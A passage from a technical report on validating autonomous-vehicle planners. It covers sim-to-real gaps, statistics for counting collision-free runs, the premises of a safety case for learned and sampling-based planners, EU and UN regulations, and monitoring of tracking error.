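| Hybrid A* with optimisation | 0.871 m | 81.6 | 72.9 | 41.8 |
| PDM-Closed | not tested | 92.8 | 75.2 | not tested |
| UniAD's own planner | 0.947 m | not tested | not tested | 32.0 |

A lattice planner samples many smooth curves around a reference line and picks the best. It scores 8 points higher than hybrid A*, a grid search over drivable arcs, on nuPlan's standard scenes, but 7 points lower on HUGSIM, a simulator with photorealistic images. Rankings also change within nuPlan, where PDM-Closed scores higher than the lattice planner on the standard scenes but lower on the hard ones, in which the other cars also react.

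Differences between the benchmarks help explain the reversal. nuPlan gives every planner the exact positions of other road users and a detailed map, whereas on HUGSIM the textbook planners had to work from UniAD's imperfect perception. The searched paths often cut corners through the oncoming lane, which nuPlan penalises and HUGSIM does not.

The definition of a collision can also reverse the ranking of two planners. On nuScenes, which only compares planned paths with recorded driving, the lattice planner collided in 0.14% of cases and UniAD's planner in 0.53% when the test used the car's true outline. With a coarser box that ignores the car's heading, the lattice planner collided in 0.75% of cases and UniAD's in 0.28%. Look traced most of the lattice planner's extra collisions to two scenes in which the car was stationary and the coarse test put its box in the wrong place.

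HUGSIM mostly scores the planned points rather than the motion that follows, and nuScenes doesn't simulate driving at all. A good result on these benchmarks is a reason to try a planner, since it suggests sensible decisions in traffic, but it gives almost no information about how closely a real car will follow the planned paths.

### Simulated failures on real cars

An inexact simulation can still be useful if the situations that go wrong in it also go wrong on the road. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran an early test of this with a Lincoln MKZ and Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system that is now long out of date. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. They simulated 1,294 versions of the scene with different timings. In 2% of them, the centre of the car came within 2.5 m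 of the pedestrian, which they counted as unsafe.

Researchers repeated seven versions of the simulated scene on a test track, driving 23 runs with a soft dummy on a moving platform as the pedestrian. Of the 8 runs that repeated an unsafe simulation, 5 were unsafe on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs that repeated a safe simulation, 14 were safe. If the simulated and track results were unrelated, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. That figure assumes independent runs, but repeated runs of the same scene are not fully independent.

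Individual distances were much less predictable. In one scene, the closest approach was 5.85 m in simulation but 1.94 m on the track. In another, it ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m over five runs. Part of the spread arose because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

None of the six unsafe runs appears to have been a tracking failure. Fremont and colleagues attribute four to Apollo switching between yielding and going first, one to Apollo wrongly predicting the pedestrian's movement, and one to it failing to detect the pedestrian. The study therefore supports using simulation to find bad decisions, but not to measure tracking error. In the two runs they plotted, the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, which they suggest happened because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope poorly. A simulator that left out understeer would also make the car turn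 too sharply, though probably only slightly at that speed.

In the same work, eight people spent half a day setting up the scene for the track tests, and about 25 runs took another half day.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested two stages between simulation and the real world, using a small camera-equipped car. In the first, the car drives around an empty track while its software receives simulated sensor data. In the second, the software receives real sensor data with virtual obstacles drawn into it. They used a modular system, which detects obstacles with a depth sensor, plans with a lattice and tracks the plan with pure pursuit, and an end-to-end system, a neural network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

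| System and scene | Real world | Pure simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, virtual obstacles in real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, obstacles at a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

In the same scene, simulation was too optimistic about the modular system and too pessimistic about the end-to-end one. Only the runs with real sensor data matched the real failures. The modular comparison is weak on its own because it has so few runs. A difference of 4 against 0 in eight runs each would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

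Lambertenghi and colleagues then gave the modular planner the true obstacle positions. The planner succeeded in all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones, so perception had caused the failures. This test is an easy way to separate sensing errors from tracking errors, and it works for any planner that takes a map as input. If collisions continue with the true positions, the cause is mismatch, the tracker, delay or the planner itself.

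The simulated car also turned more tightly than the real one. Its average turning radius was 0.98 m in both directions, while the real car averaged 1.79 m to the left and 1.14 m to the right. An uncorrected steering offset would explain the real car's asymmetry. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that the simulator was calibrated on right turns only. Driving every test path in both directions would have exposed the problem. In tests without obstacles, the simulated car strayed from the real car's path by 0.07 to 0.13 m on most routes and by 0.38 m on a sharp turn, which is a lot for a car this small.

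They recommend pure simulation to cover many situations, a real car with simulated sensors to refine control, and virtual obstacles in real data to check perception. An engineer who only wants to measure tracking error can skip the simulated images in the second stage and give the planner a software map instead.

### Rankings that reverse on hardware

Maghsoumi and Fallah call it a performance flip when the best controller in simulation does worse than others on the real car. Kellerman's *From Simulation to Reality* (2026) describes a clear example from Stellenbosch University. Xiangyiming Kong compared three controllers on an F1TENTH car: pure pursuit, MPC, and model predictive contouring control (MPCC), which can leave the centre line to take a bend faster.

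Kong added noise and delay to the simulator, where MPCC had the best lap times and pure pursuit struggled with sharp turns. But on the real car, pure pursuit worked reasonably well from the start, while MPC and MPCC couldn't complete a lap at the target speeds.

The main cause was the position estimate, not the vehicle model. The car located itself with a laser scanner, which had few distinct features to detect in a long smooth corridor, and its estimate was 226 ms old on average. At 2 m/s, the estimate therefore lags the car's true position by about 0.45 m. MPC and MPCC start every prediction from that wrong position. Pure pursuit remains stable with this delay at 2 m/s if its look-ahead is longer than about 0.9 m, according to the stability limit derived earlier for a straight path.

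Kong smoothed the position estimate, predicted the car's present position from an older estimate and penalised rapid steering on straights. MPC then drove smoothly at up to 2 m/s. MPCC still failed because the car's computer could update its commands only 3 times a second, compared with 19 for the other controllers. At 1 m/s, the car travelled 0.33 m between MPCC updates. Running MPCC on the same computer with a simulated car would have revealed the problem before the real car drove.

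The F1TENTH comparison that Saeed and colleagues cite had the same result. Both cases involve small cars with weak computers, so a full-size car with a faster computer may well run MPC without trouble. But a simple tracker should stay in the test programme until the real car has driven with both it and MPC, even if the simple tracker ranks last in simulation.

### Comparing simulated and real error

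Researchers often compare a simulator with the car by correlating their signals. García Daza, Izquierdo and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-real transfer and reality gap modeling in model predictive control*, used two correlation measures on path-tracking data from the CARLA simulator and real traffic. Correlation shows whether two signals rise and fall together, but it ignores their size. A simulator that always predicts half the real tracking error would get a perfect score on both measures, and a margin based on its predictions would be half as large as necessary.

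The comparison should therefore be in metres. The engineer replays each planned path in the simulator with the same tracker and records the largest loss of clearance, where it occurred and how late the car was. One run per path is not enough because results vary from run to run. Sagmeister and colleagues got different results from identical runs because their programs ran in parallel with varying timing and the tracker's solver didn't always return the same answer.

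One way to check a simulator is to simulate a path 19 times and then drive it once with the real car. If the simulator is accurate, the real run is one more draw from the same distribution, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being worse than all 19 simulated runs. If the real car does worse than all 19 on two or three different paths, the simulator is too optimistic.

Fremont and colleagues simulated each of four track runs five times, using the timings measured on the track. On a scale that combines distance and time, the simulated car differed from the real one by 0.9 to 1.4 on average, while the simulations differed from each other by only 0.2 to 0.4, so most of the gap was not random variation. They concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

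### How many clean runs

Suppose a planner has a collision rate p and every run is independent. The probability of n runs without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing such a clean record is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For the ten clean runs of DiTree's car this is 26%. (The 31% given earlier is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which allows 2.5% for error at each end. When the only question is whether the rate is low enough, the one-sided limit is the appropriate one.)

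| Collision rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Runs needed with no collision | Runs needed with one collision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

At the pace of Fremont and colleagues, 299 runs would take about twelve half-days of driving, plus setup time. Even then, 1% is a high collision rate for a car that passes hundreds of parked vehicles a day.

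A good planner can also fail the test. If the true collision rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the chance of 299 clean runs is only 22%. At 0.1% it is 74%. To allow for this, the team should fix the number of runs and the permitted number of collisions before testing starts. If it restarts the count after each collision without changing the software, it will eventually get 299 clean runs from almost any planner.

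The calculation also assumes that the runs are a fair sample of the situations the car will meet, so nobody can estimate a collision rate from deliberately difficult scenes. Fremont and colleagues recorded 6 unsafe runs out of 23, but they had chosen some of the scenes because the car failed in them in simulation.

### Using simulation to save real runs

Real runs become more informative if the team also simulates each of them. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a standard statistical technique called control variates:

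$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F_i - \beta G_i\right) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

F is the result of a real run, for example the largest loss of clearance. G is the simulated result for the same scene, and G′ the simulated results for k further scenes that nobody drove. The second sum is an average over many cheap simulations, and the first corrects it with the difference between simulation and reality. The constant β scales the simulated results, so a simulator that always predicts half the real error does no harm. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

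$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)\mathrm{Var}(F)$$

where ρ is the correlation between the simulated and real results. Without simulation the variance would be Var(F)/n, so everything depends on ρ. The next table shows how many paired runs give the same precision as 300 real runs alone, if the team also simulates 3,000 other scenes.

| Correlation ρ | Paired runs needed |
|---|---|
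| 0.9 | 62 |
| 0.7 | 161 |
| 0.5 | 231 |
| 0.3 | 276 |

If the raw correlation ρ between simulated and real results is low, Luo and colleagues train a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and features of the scene. This can raise ρ considerably, but the runs used to train the model can't also be used in the estimate.

The technique estimates averages and is of little help with rare collisions. If no real run ends in a collision, every F is zero, so the simulated results cannot correlate with the real ones. The formula then gives a variance of zero because the sample is too small, not because the estimate is certain, and the 299 runs are still necessary. Luo and colleagues write that measuring rare, extreme results is critical but not the focus of their work.

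Even with some collisions in the data, pairing saves only a modest share of the runs unless simulated and real collisions happen in the same scenes. Suppose a planner collides in 1% of scenes in simulation and 1% in reality, and half of the simulated collisions recur on the real car. The correlation is then about 0.5, and pairing saves at most a quarter of the runs. Pairing would have saved nothing for the modular planner of Lambertenghi and colleagues at the bend, because the planner failed half of its real runs and none of its simulated ones.

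The scenes for the paired runs and the extra simulations also have to come from the same distribution. A team that drives only on dry tarmac can't combine those results with simulations of rain.

Pairing is therefore most useful for quantities that vary in every run, such as the average loss of clearance. It can also help after a software update. The real runs must use the new version, but Luo and colleagues allow results from an earlier version to replace the simulation. So a team that repeats some of its old scenes with the new software can still use the rest of its old runs.

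## What can be claimed for a learned or sampling-based planner

The 299 clean runs that rule out a 1% collision rate cover only the kind of driving the team sampled. To claim more, the team has to argue from the planner's output to the movement of the real car. If all five of these premises hold, the car can't hit a stationary obstacle:

1. Planned path. Every path keeps the whole car body at least the margin away from every obstacle on the map, provided the car moves as the planning model predicts.
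2. Map. The obstacles are where the map puts them, to within a known error.
3. Tracking. The map error and the clearance lost through tracking error together stay below the margin.
4. Timing. A new plan is ready before the car needs it, or the car can stop safely on the old one.
5. Conditions. The car drives only at the speeds, with the loads and on the surfaces that the evidence covers.

### Evidence for each premise

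The premise about the planned path is the easiest to test, because the test involves only software. Planners commonly check for collisions only at separate moments, so a corner of the car can cut across an obstacle in between. Shi ran OBCA, a widely used optimisation method for parking, on 820 parking and manoeuvring problems with a required clearance of 10 cm. In 76 of them, the planned path passed through an obstacle between two checks.

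Shi also derives how far a corner can stray. If its acceleration never exceeds M and the checks are h seconds apart, the corner stays within

$$\varepsilon = \frac{M h^2}{8}$$

of the straight line between its two checked positions. For 4 m/s² this is 12.5 cm with checks every 0.5 s, but only 5 mm with checks every 0.1 s. A planner can therefore check more often or add ε to the margin. A separate program should also check the final path, after smoothing, with the full outline of the car. Thousands of random maps cost only computing time.

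The premise that the car's map is accurate has to be supported by measured errors. An engineer can survey the walls and posts on a test site and compare their true distances with those on the map, at the speeds and in the light the car will encounter. Hassidof and colleagues assumed full knowledge of every obstacle, and Shi's obstacles are also static and known, so neither result covers moving obstacles such as pedestrians. For these, the map also has to predict the next few seconds correctly, and the evidence has to include how often that prediction fails.

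The tracking premise needs a bound on tracking error, from a proof or from recorded runs, that applies to the paths this planner produces. The bound should cover the loss of clearance for the car's whole body.

The timing figure that matters is the slowest planning time on the car's own computer. DiTree took an average of 23 s to plan for the simulated car, with a standard deviation of 27 s, even on a powerful desktop graphics card. Shi's planner took a median of 5.8 s, but one case in ten took more than 26.9 s. A parked car can wait that long, but a moving car needs another plan to follow until the new one is ready.

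Once Shi's planner has found a first feasible path, every later improvement is also a complete, collision-free path in the planning model. Shi checked 7,103 of these intermediate results and all were usable, so if the planner is interrupted at that stage, the car still has a path to drive. If it is interrupted before finding the first feasible path, the car has no new path.

Hassidof and colleagues suggest planning short stretches and replanning as the map changes. But a short collision-free stretch can end in a position from which a collision is unavoidable, and most of DiTree's tree consisted of such positions in the Corridor scenario. Each short plan should therefore end with the car stopped, as in the method of Kousik and colleagues.

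The software can enforce most of the premise about conditions by rejecting any plan that exceeds the tested speed or sideways acceleration. It can't control the road's grip, so the team has to assume a cautious friction value and test on a surface at least that slippery.

The share of trips on which at least one premise fails is at most the sum of the premises' failure rates, whether or not the failures are related. If the map error exceeds its allowance on 0.5% of trips, the tracking error on 1% and the planning time on 0.5%, that share is at most 2%. The collision rate should be lower, because a car that breaks a premise isn't always next to an obstacle.

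DiTree's ten clean runs on the real car show how little a clean record can establish. Motion capture, a matching map and planning in advance satisfied the map and timing premises. The runs don't separately support the other three premises, because DiTree had no required margin, Hassidof and colleagues don't report a collision check after smoothing, and the test covered one corner.

### What DiTree's theorem guarantees

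Hassidof and colleagues prove that DiTree is probabilistically complete. If a solution with positive clearance exists in the planning model, the probability of finding a solution after k samples is at least

$$1 - a\,e^{-bk}$$

where a and b are positive constants that don't depend on k. The probability of failure therefore falls exponentially as the search continues. The proof adapts an earlier one for RRT:

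1. Take any solution with positive clearance and mark states along it at equal time intervals.
2. Surround each marked state with a small region, chosen so that a command close to the right one takes the car from one region to the next without a collision.
3. Show that each round of the search has a fixed minimum probability of reaching the next region. This is the product of three probabilities: selecting a node in the current region, drawing a suitable duration, and drawing suitable commands.
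4. Because this minimum stays the same as the tree grows, the search almost certainly reaches the last region, which lies inside the goal, if it runs for long enough.

The minimum probability can be tiny. RRT draws one command and holds it for the whole segment, while DiTree draws a sequence of 64. The proof requires every command in that sequence to be close to the right value. If each one were close with an independent probability of 0.9, the whole sequence would succeed with a probability of about 0.0012. If each probability were 0.5, the result would be about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. A trained network's commands aren't independent, so the true value is probably much higher, but the theorem gives no useful estimate of how long a search will take.

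In four of the 15 simulated scenarios, RRT found no path in any of its 20 two-minute runs, even though it has the same kind of guarantee. DiTree found paths in 45 to 65% of its runs in those four scenarios, so paths did exist. A search that times out therefore doesn't prove that no path exists.

The proof doesn't cover two details of the tested planner. It assumes branches of random length, but the tested branches all had 64 commands. It also requires a network that can propose any command sequence. Hassidof and colleagues derive this property for a network that transforms random numbers through a continuous flow, whereas the tested network takes one large step. In standard flow matching, one step from a perfectly trained network gives nearly the same result for every random start, namely the average of the training examples for that situation. A real network is imperfect, and DiTree's random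 targets add variety, but the proof doesn't show that the proposals cover every sequence. Adding a little random noise to each proposal would fix this, as Hassidof and colleagues point out for other generative methods.

The abstract calls DiTree's solutions "provably-safe", which is true only for the planning model and the map. The theorem is about finding a path, which may clear a wall by only a millimetre. If the planner first enlarges every obstacle by the margin, the same reasoning applies to the enlarged map. The search will then eventually find a path that keeps the margin, provided one exists with a little extra clearance.

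### What Shi's theorem guarantees

Shi's guarantee is closer to what a safety argument needs, because it covers the collision itself. Every path the planner returns keeps the whole rectangular car body clear of obstacles, both at the checks and between them. The planner found such a path for 818 of the 820 problems.

Shi states that the guarantees hold for the planning model, not for a physical vehicle. Even within the model, the proof does not exactly match a real run, because it treats each time interval separately, starting from the planned state, while a real run starts once and accumulates numerical error. The difference stayed within 0.03 mm on all 818 paths. Shi describes this as a measurement, not a guarantee, but it is far too small to matter next to tracking error.

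The theorem therefore supports only one of the five premises, the one about the planned path. The premise about tracking needs a separate result, such as the error bound of Li and colleagues, and evidence that disturbances to the real car stay within the range the bound assumes.

### Why a collision check keeps the model's error

A neural network can propose a path through a wall. *NeuroSMPC*, by Pal, Sharma and colleagues (2023), is a planner built to catch such mistakes. Its network takes five recent occupancy grids and the route and proposes a sequence of speeds and turning rates. The software then does the following:

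1. Draw many variations of the proposed sequence at random.
2. Simulate each one with the planning model.
3. Give an infinite cost to any that hits an obstacle, and a low cost to smooth ones.
4. Drive the first command of the cheapest sequence, then start again with new sensor data.

Pal and colleagues trained the network in the CARLA simulator and ran it on a real car on their campus. The network's proposal sometimes led into an obstacle, but the software found a variation that avoided it.

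The check works however bad the network is, because it never relies on the network's judgement. It rejects every sequence that hits an obstacle in simulation, so a poor network can only leave the planner with fewer good candidates. (If every candidate collides, every cost is infinite, and the car needs a fallback such as braking.)

If the real car ends up 30 cm from where the model predicts, drawing more candidates doesn't correct the error, because the planner evaluates them all with the same model.

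NeuroSMPC models the car as a unicycle, which has a speed and a turning rate but no wheelbase or steering angle. At 2 m/s and a turning rate of 1 radian per second, the model moves 0.92 m sideways in one second. A car with a 2.7 m wheelbase and 30° of steering moves at most 0.42 m sideways over the same distance. The check could therefore approve a swerve that the real car would undershoot by half a metre. Pal and colleagues' smoothness cost discourages abrupt changes in turning rate but doesn't limit how tightly the model turns. Replanning after every command corrects some of the error if there is still room.

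A planner that picks the shortest or fastest of thousands of candidate paths tends to pick those on which the model overstates what the car can do, for example because they use all the steering the model allows. Tracking error can therefore be larger on the chosen paths than on a random sample of candidates, so an engineer should measure it on the chosen paths.

### Sampling-based, learned and combined planners

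| Premise | Sampling-based | Learned, no collision check | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path | Test the collision checker | Only test runs can support it | Test the collision checker |
| Map | Measure the map error | Also test how the network reacts to map errors | Measure the map error |
| Tracking | Measure on the planner's own paths, after smoothing | Measure again after every retraining | Measure again after every retraining |
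| Timing | Search time varies widely | Nearly constant | Search time varies, and the network adds to it |
| Conditions | Tested speeds, loads and surfaces | These, and situations like the training data | These, but unfamiliar situations mainly cause failed searches |

A sampling-based planner has the advantage of not relying on training data, which may be unrepresentative. An unfamiliar map may slow it down, but the collision check works the same way, and an engineer can trace why the planner rejected each motion. Its weaknesses are jerky paths and unpredictable search times.

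If a purely learned planner is trained on recordings of human driving and outputs positions, it needs no planning model, and its training examples are paths that real cars have driven. Model mismatch can then be smaller than with a planner that uses a kinematic bicycle model. But the network may combine those examples into a path no car has driven, and nothing stops it from planning a collision in an unfamiliar place. The team has to support the planned-path premise with test runs alone, and showing a low collision rate takes thousands of them.

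A combined planner is the easiest of the three to defend. A mistake by the network slows planning or makes it fail, but the collision check still protects the planned path. The team can retrain the network without repeating the argument that the check protects the path, but it has to measure tracking error again because the new network may choose different paths. DiTree found paths in all 15 simulated car scenarios, but its network without the search tree found none in five of them.

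The effect of a bad proposal depends on the software that repairs it. Shi shifted the starting guesses sideways until 99% of them hit an obstacle. The planner still succeeded in 96.5% of cases, while a planner that builds its free corridor around the guess succeeded in 14.1%. Shi's guesses came from a grid search, not a network, but the result suggests that a network could supply rough guesses to a planner of this kind.

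### What European and UN rules ask for

Regulators increasingly ask for a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. The premises above would form one part of such a case. In the EU, the main text is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), in its amended version of 24 March 2026. It covers fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on predefined routes and in automated parking. It defines unreasonable risk as a risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations.

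The regulation's requirements for simulation apply directly to the vehicle model. The manufacturer has to:

- document how it fitted the model's parameters to measured data;
- show that the data used to validate the model cover the functions being simulated;
- explain the modelling assumptions and where they limit the simulation;
- justify why the remaining difference between simulated and real results is acceptable for the purpose of the test;
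- store every version of the simulation software that produced data for approval.

The requirement on the remaining difference does not set a limit in metres, so the manufacturer has to propose and defend one. The requirement refers to the "tolerance for sim-real correlation", but a correlation coefficient alone would be weak evidence because it ignores the size of the error. The largest difference in loss of clearance would be much stronger evidence.

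The assessment also defines the range of conditions in which the simulation counts as evidence. If a team has compared its simulator with the car only up to 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration, the safety case shouldn't rely on results from simulated bends at 5 m/s².

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) opens the way to unlimited production of cars with automated valet parking, in which the car drives itself to a parking space. Other fully automated vehicles remain limited to 1,500 registrations per type a year. Under the extra rules for valet parking, the car may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its path. The manufacturer specifies the safety distance at which the car reacts to an object, and the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests, which include objects behind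 curves and on ramps.

The rules also require the manufacturer to handle tight curves by choosing a suitable path, which the speed ceiling alone doesn't ensure. In a garage bend of 6 m radius, a car whose kinematic planner keeps lateral acceleration below 0.5 μg can drive at up to 5.4 m/s (20 km/h) on a dry floor with μ near 1, and 3.8 m/s (14 km/h) on a wet one with μ at 0.5. Both speeds are well under the 30 km/h ceiling.

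UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself in its lane until it asks the driver to take over. It requires the car to stay in its lane without unintentionally crossing a marking. This limit applies to the path the car drives, so mismatch, tracking and localisation errors together must fit within the space between the car and the lane markings.

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved broader rules, the first global regulations for fully automated driving (Global Issues, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation 185 governs vehicle approval, and a separate global technical regulation binds manufacturers only after countries write it into their own law. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the start date.

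GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, lists the global technical regulation's requirements as a safety case, monitoring after launch, and tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It also records the explanation of a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting, that both UN texts rely less on strict pass or fail tests than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring. A team therefore can't expect the UN rules to specify a permitted tracking error.

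A proposal of 10 June 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. UN working groups are also discussing simulation as an alternative to physical tests in other vehicle rules. Their open questions include how to treat uncertainties and safety margins, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, describes the new rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

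### Voluntary standards and US practice

ISO 21448 is an international standard on hazards that arise without any malfunction. EU Regulation 2022/1426 similarly separates functional safety, which concerns malfunctions, from operational safety, which concerns the limits of a system that works as designed and disturbances such as bad weather. A failed steering motor is a functional safety problem, while a planner that ignores tyre slip and sends the car wide on a wet bend is an operational safety problem. A team that analyses only component failures will not examine its planning model.

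UL 4600 is a US standard for the safety case of an autonomous product. It lists the topics the safety case must cover but lets the manufacturer choose the tests and acceptance limits. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the safety case still holds once the vehicle is in use. For the tracking premise, a natural indicator is how often the loss of clearance exceeds its allowance.

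Neither standard gives a formula for the margin or a required accuracy for the vehicle model.

US federal regulators have traditionally not approved vehicles before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls. Evidence about vehicle dynamics therefore matters mostly when something has gone wrong. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports a UN official as saying that the US had endorsed the global technical regulation. The law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), describes the regulation's central idea as a safety case, without a single performance threshold. The US would still need federal rulemaking to apply the regulation to manufacturers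 there.

### Recalls and fleet crash rates

Collisions caused by tracking error are hard to count from official records. The crash reports that companies file with NHTSA describe circumstances such as the car's movement before the crash and the point of contact, but they have no category for tracking error. A car that planned to pass a post at 40 cm but strayed 45 cm toward it can leave the same record as a car that failed to detect the post.

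Recall reports name a cause, but it often lies in a part of the software other than the planner. The robotaxi company Cruise recalled its software in 2023 after one of its cars ran into the back of a San Francisco bus, because the software had wrongly predicted how the articulated bus would move. Waymo's recall of February 2024 followed collisions between two of its driverless taxis and the same pickup truck, which was being towed at an unusual angle. The software had misjudged where the truck would go.

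In 2022, an automated truck operated by TuSimple swerved into a concrete barrier in Arizona. According to an internal company report, the truck swerved because it carried out a steering command that was about two and a half minutes old. The timing premise had failed, so checking the age of every command would have prevented the crash, while a more accurate vehicle model would not have.

These cases are examples, not a survey, so they can't show that tracking errors rarely cause crashes. Small scrapes in garages, where tracking error is a likely cause, may also never lead to a recall.

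Fleet-wide crash rates have a different limitation. Waymo's comparison of its injury crashes per mile with those of human drivers is useful evidence about the complete service, but the total includes crashes from every cause, such as another driver hitting a stationary robotaxi. Suppose a fleet has 100 injury crashes in 100 million miles and tracking error caused one of them. If a software update tripled the crashes caused by tracking error, the expected total would rise to 102. Chance alone changes such a count by about 10 either way, so nobody would notice the increase in the total.

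A low injury rate in a fleet shows that tracking error isn't causing many injuries there. The result depends on the fleet's cars, tracker, margins, speeds and streets, so a team with a different car can't use it to support its own planner.

### Logging tracking error

Tracking error is much more informative than crashes because every trip produces thousands of measurements. The car should record, with a common clock:

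- the planned position, heading and speed for each moment, and the estimated actual ones;
- the planned clearance, and the clearance the sensors measured;
- the commanded and measured steering angle;
- the age of the plan in use, and the computing time of the next one;
- the load, if known, and the software version.

The measured clearance matters because the tracker can't detect an error in the car's position estimate. If the plan has 0.50 m of clearance to a wall, the tracker reports an error of 0.05 m and the laser scanner measures 0.30 m, about 0.15 m of the lost clearance must come from the map or the position estimate.

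The log can also reveal model mismatch before it becomes a large tracking error. The software compares the measured turning rate with the one that the corrected kinematic model predicts:

$$r = \frac{v \tan\delta}{L\,(1 + K_u v^2)}$$

With the 300 kg of rear load considered earlier, the Nissan Leaf would turn about 9% faster than predicted at 10 m/s. In a bend with a turning rate of 0.2 radians per second, the difference is 0.018 radians (1°) per second, which an ordinary gyroscope can detect once software averages out the noise. The tracker may hide this change completely until the car needs its full steering range.

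### Alarm thresholds

One useful alarm compares the number of trips that exceed the statistical bound with the number expected. If the margin rests on a 95% bound, about 5 trips in 100 should exceed it. At that rate, the chance of 10 or more in 100 is about 3%, so 10 is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. The team should also look at exceedances by location, speed and vehicle, because a single corner can account for all of them.

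The other alarm stops the car during a trip, and the margin has to include room for the car's drift while it stops. In the earlier budget for a narrow gap at 3 m/s, the 0.32 m margin consisted of 0.22 m for tracking and heading error and 0.10 m for localisation. An alarm at 0.22 m would come too late, because the car keeps drifting over the 3 m it needs to stop. A heading error of 1° adds 0.05 m over that distance. The margin should therefore be 0.37 m, which increases the narrowest gap for the 1.96 m wide car from 2.60 to 2.70 m.

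This alarm works only for errors that grow slowly. Suppose the front tyres lose all grip in a bend of 6 m radius. The car goes straight on, and over the same 3 m it moves

$$\frac{d^2}{2R} = \frac{3^2}{2 \times 6} = 0.75\ \text{m}$$

away from the path, even if the brakes still work perfectly. No practical margin covers that, so a cautious speed limit in the bend has to prevent it.

Position estimates sometimes jump briefly, and a car that brakes hard at every jump creates a hazard. The EU's valet-parking rules allow the trip to continue if a temporary localisation error only makes the car appear to have left its permitted area. Requiring the error to persist for 0.3 s before braking would filter out many jumps. At 3 m/s, this adds 0.9 m of travel and, with the same heading error, less than 2 cm of drift.

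### Fallback

If the turning rate no longer fits the model, or tracking error is growing but still within its allowance, the car can slow down and use a larger margin. EU Regulation 2022/1426 includes a temporary speed reduction among the strategies a system may use. If the error reaches the alarm threshold or no valid plan is available, the car should stop, which the regulation calls a minimal risk manoeuvre.

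Stopping is safe only if the car has room to do it. The planner should check a braking path alongside every normal path, using the same margin and a cautious friction value. It should store the braking path on the computer that controls the brakes, so the car doesn't need a new plan if planning fails. The car should keep steering as it stops, since braking with its wheels straight in a bend would take it out of its lane.

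Before the car resumes driving, the software should check whether the problem that stopped it is gone. If the problem was a late plan, a restart may be enough, but if the steering no longer responds as the model predicts, the car should stay parked until someone has repeated the steering measurements.
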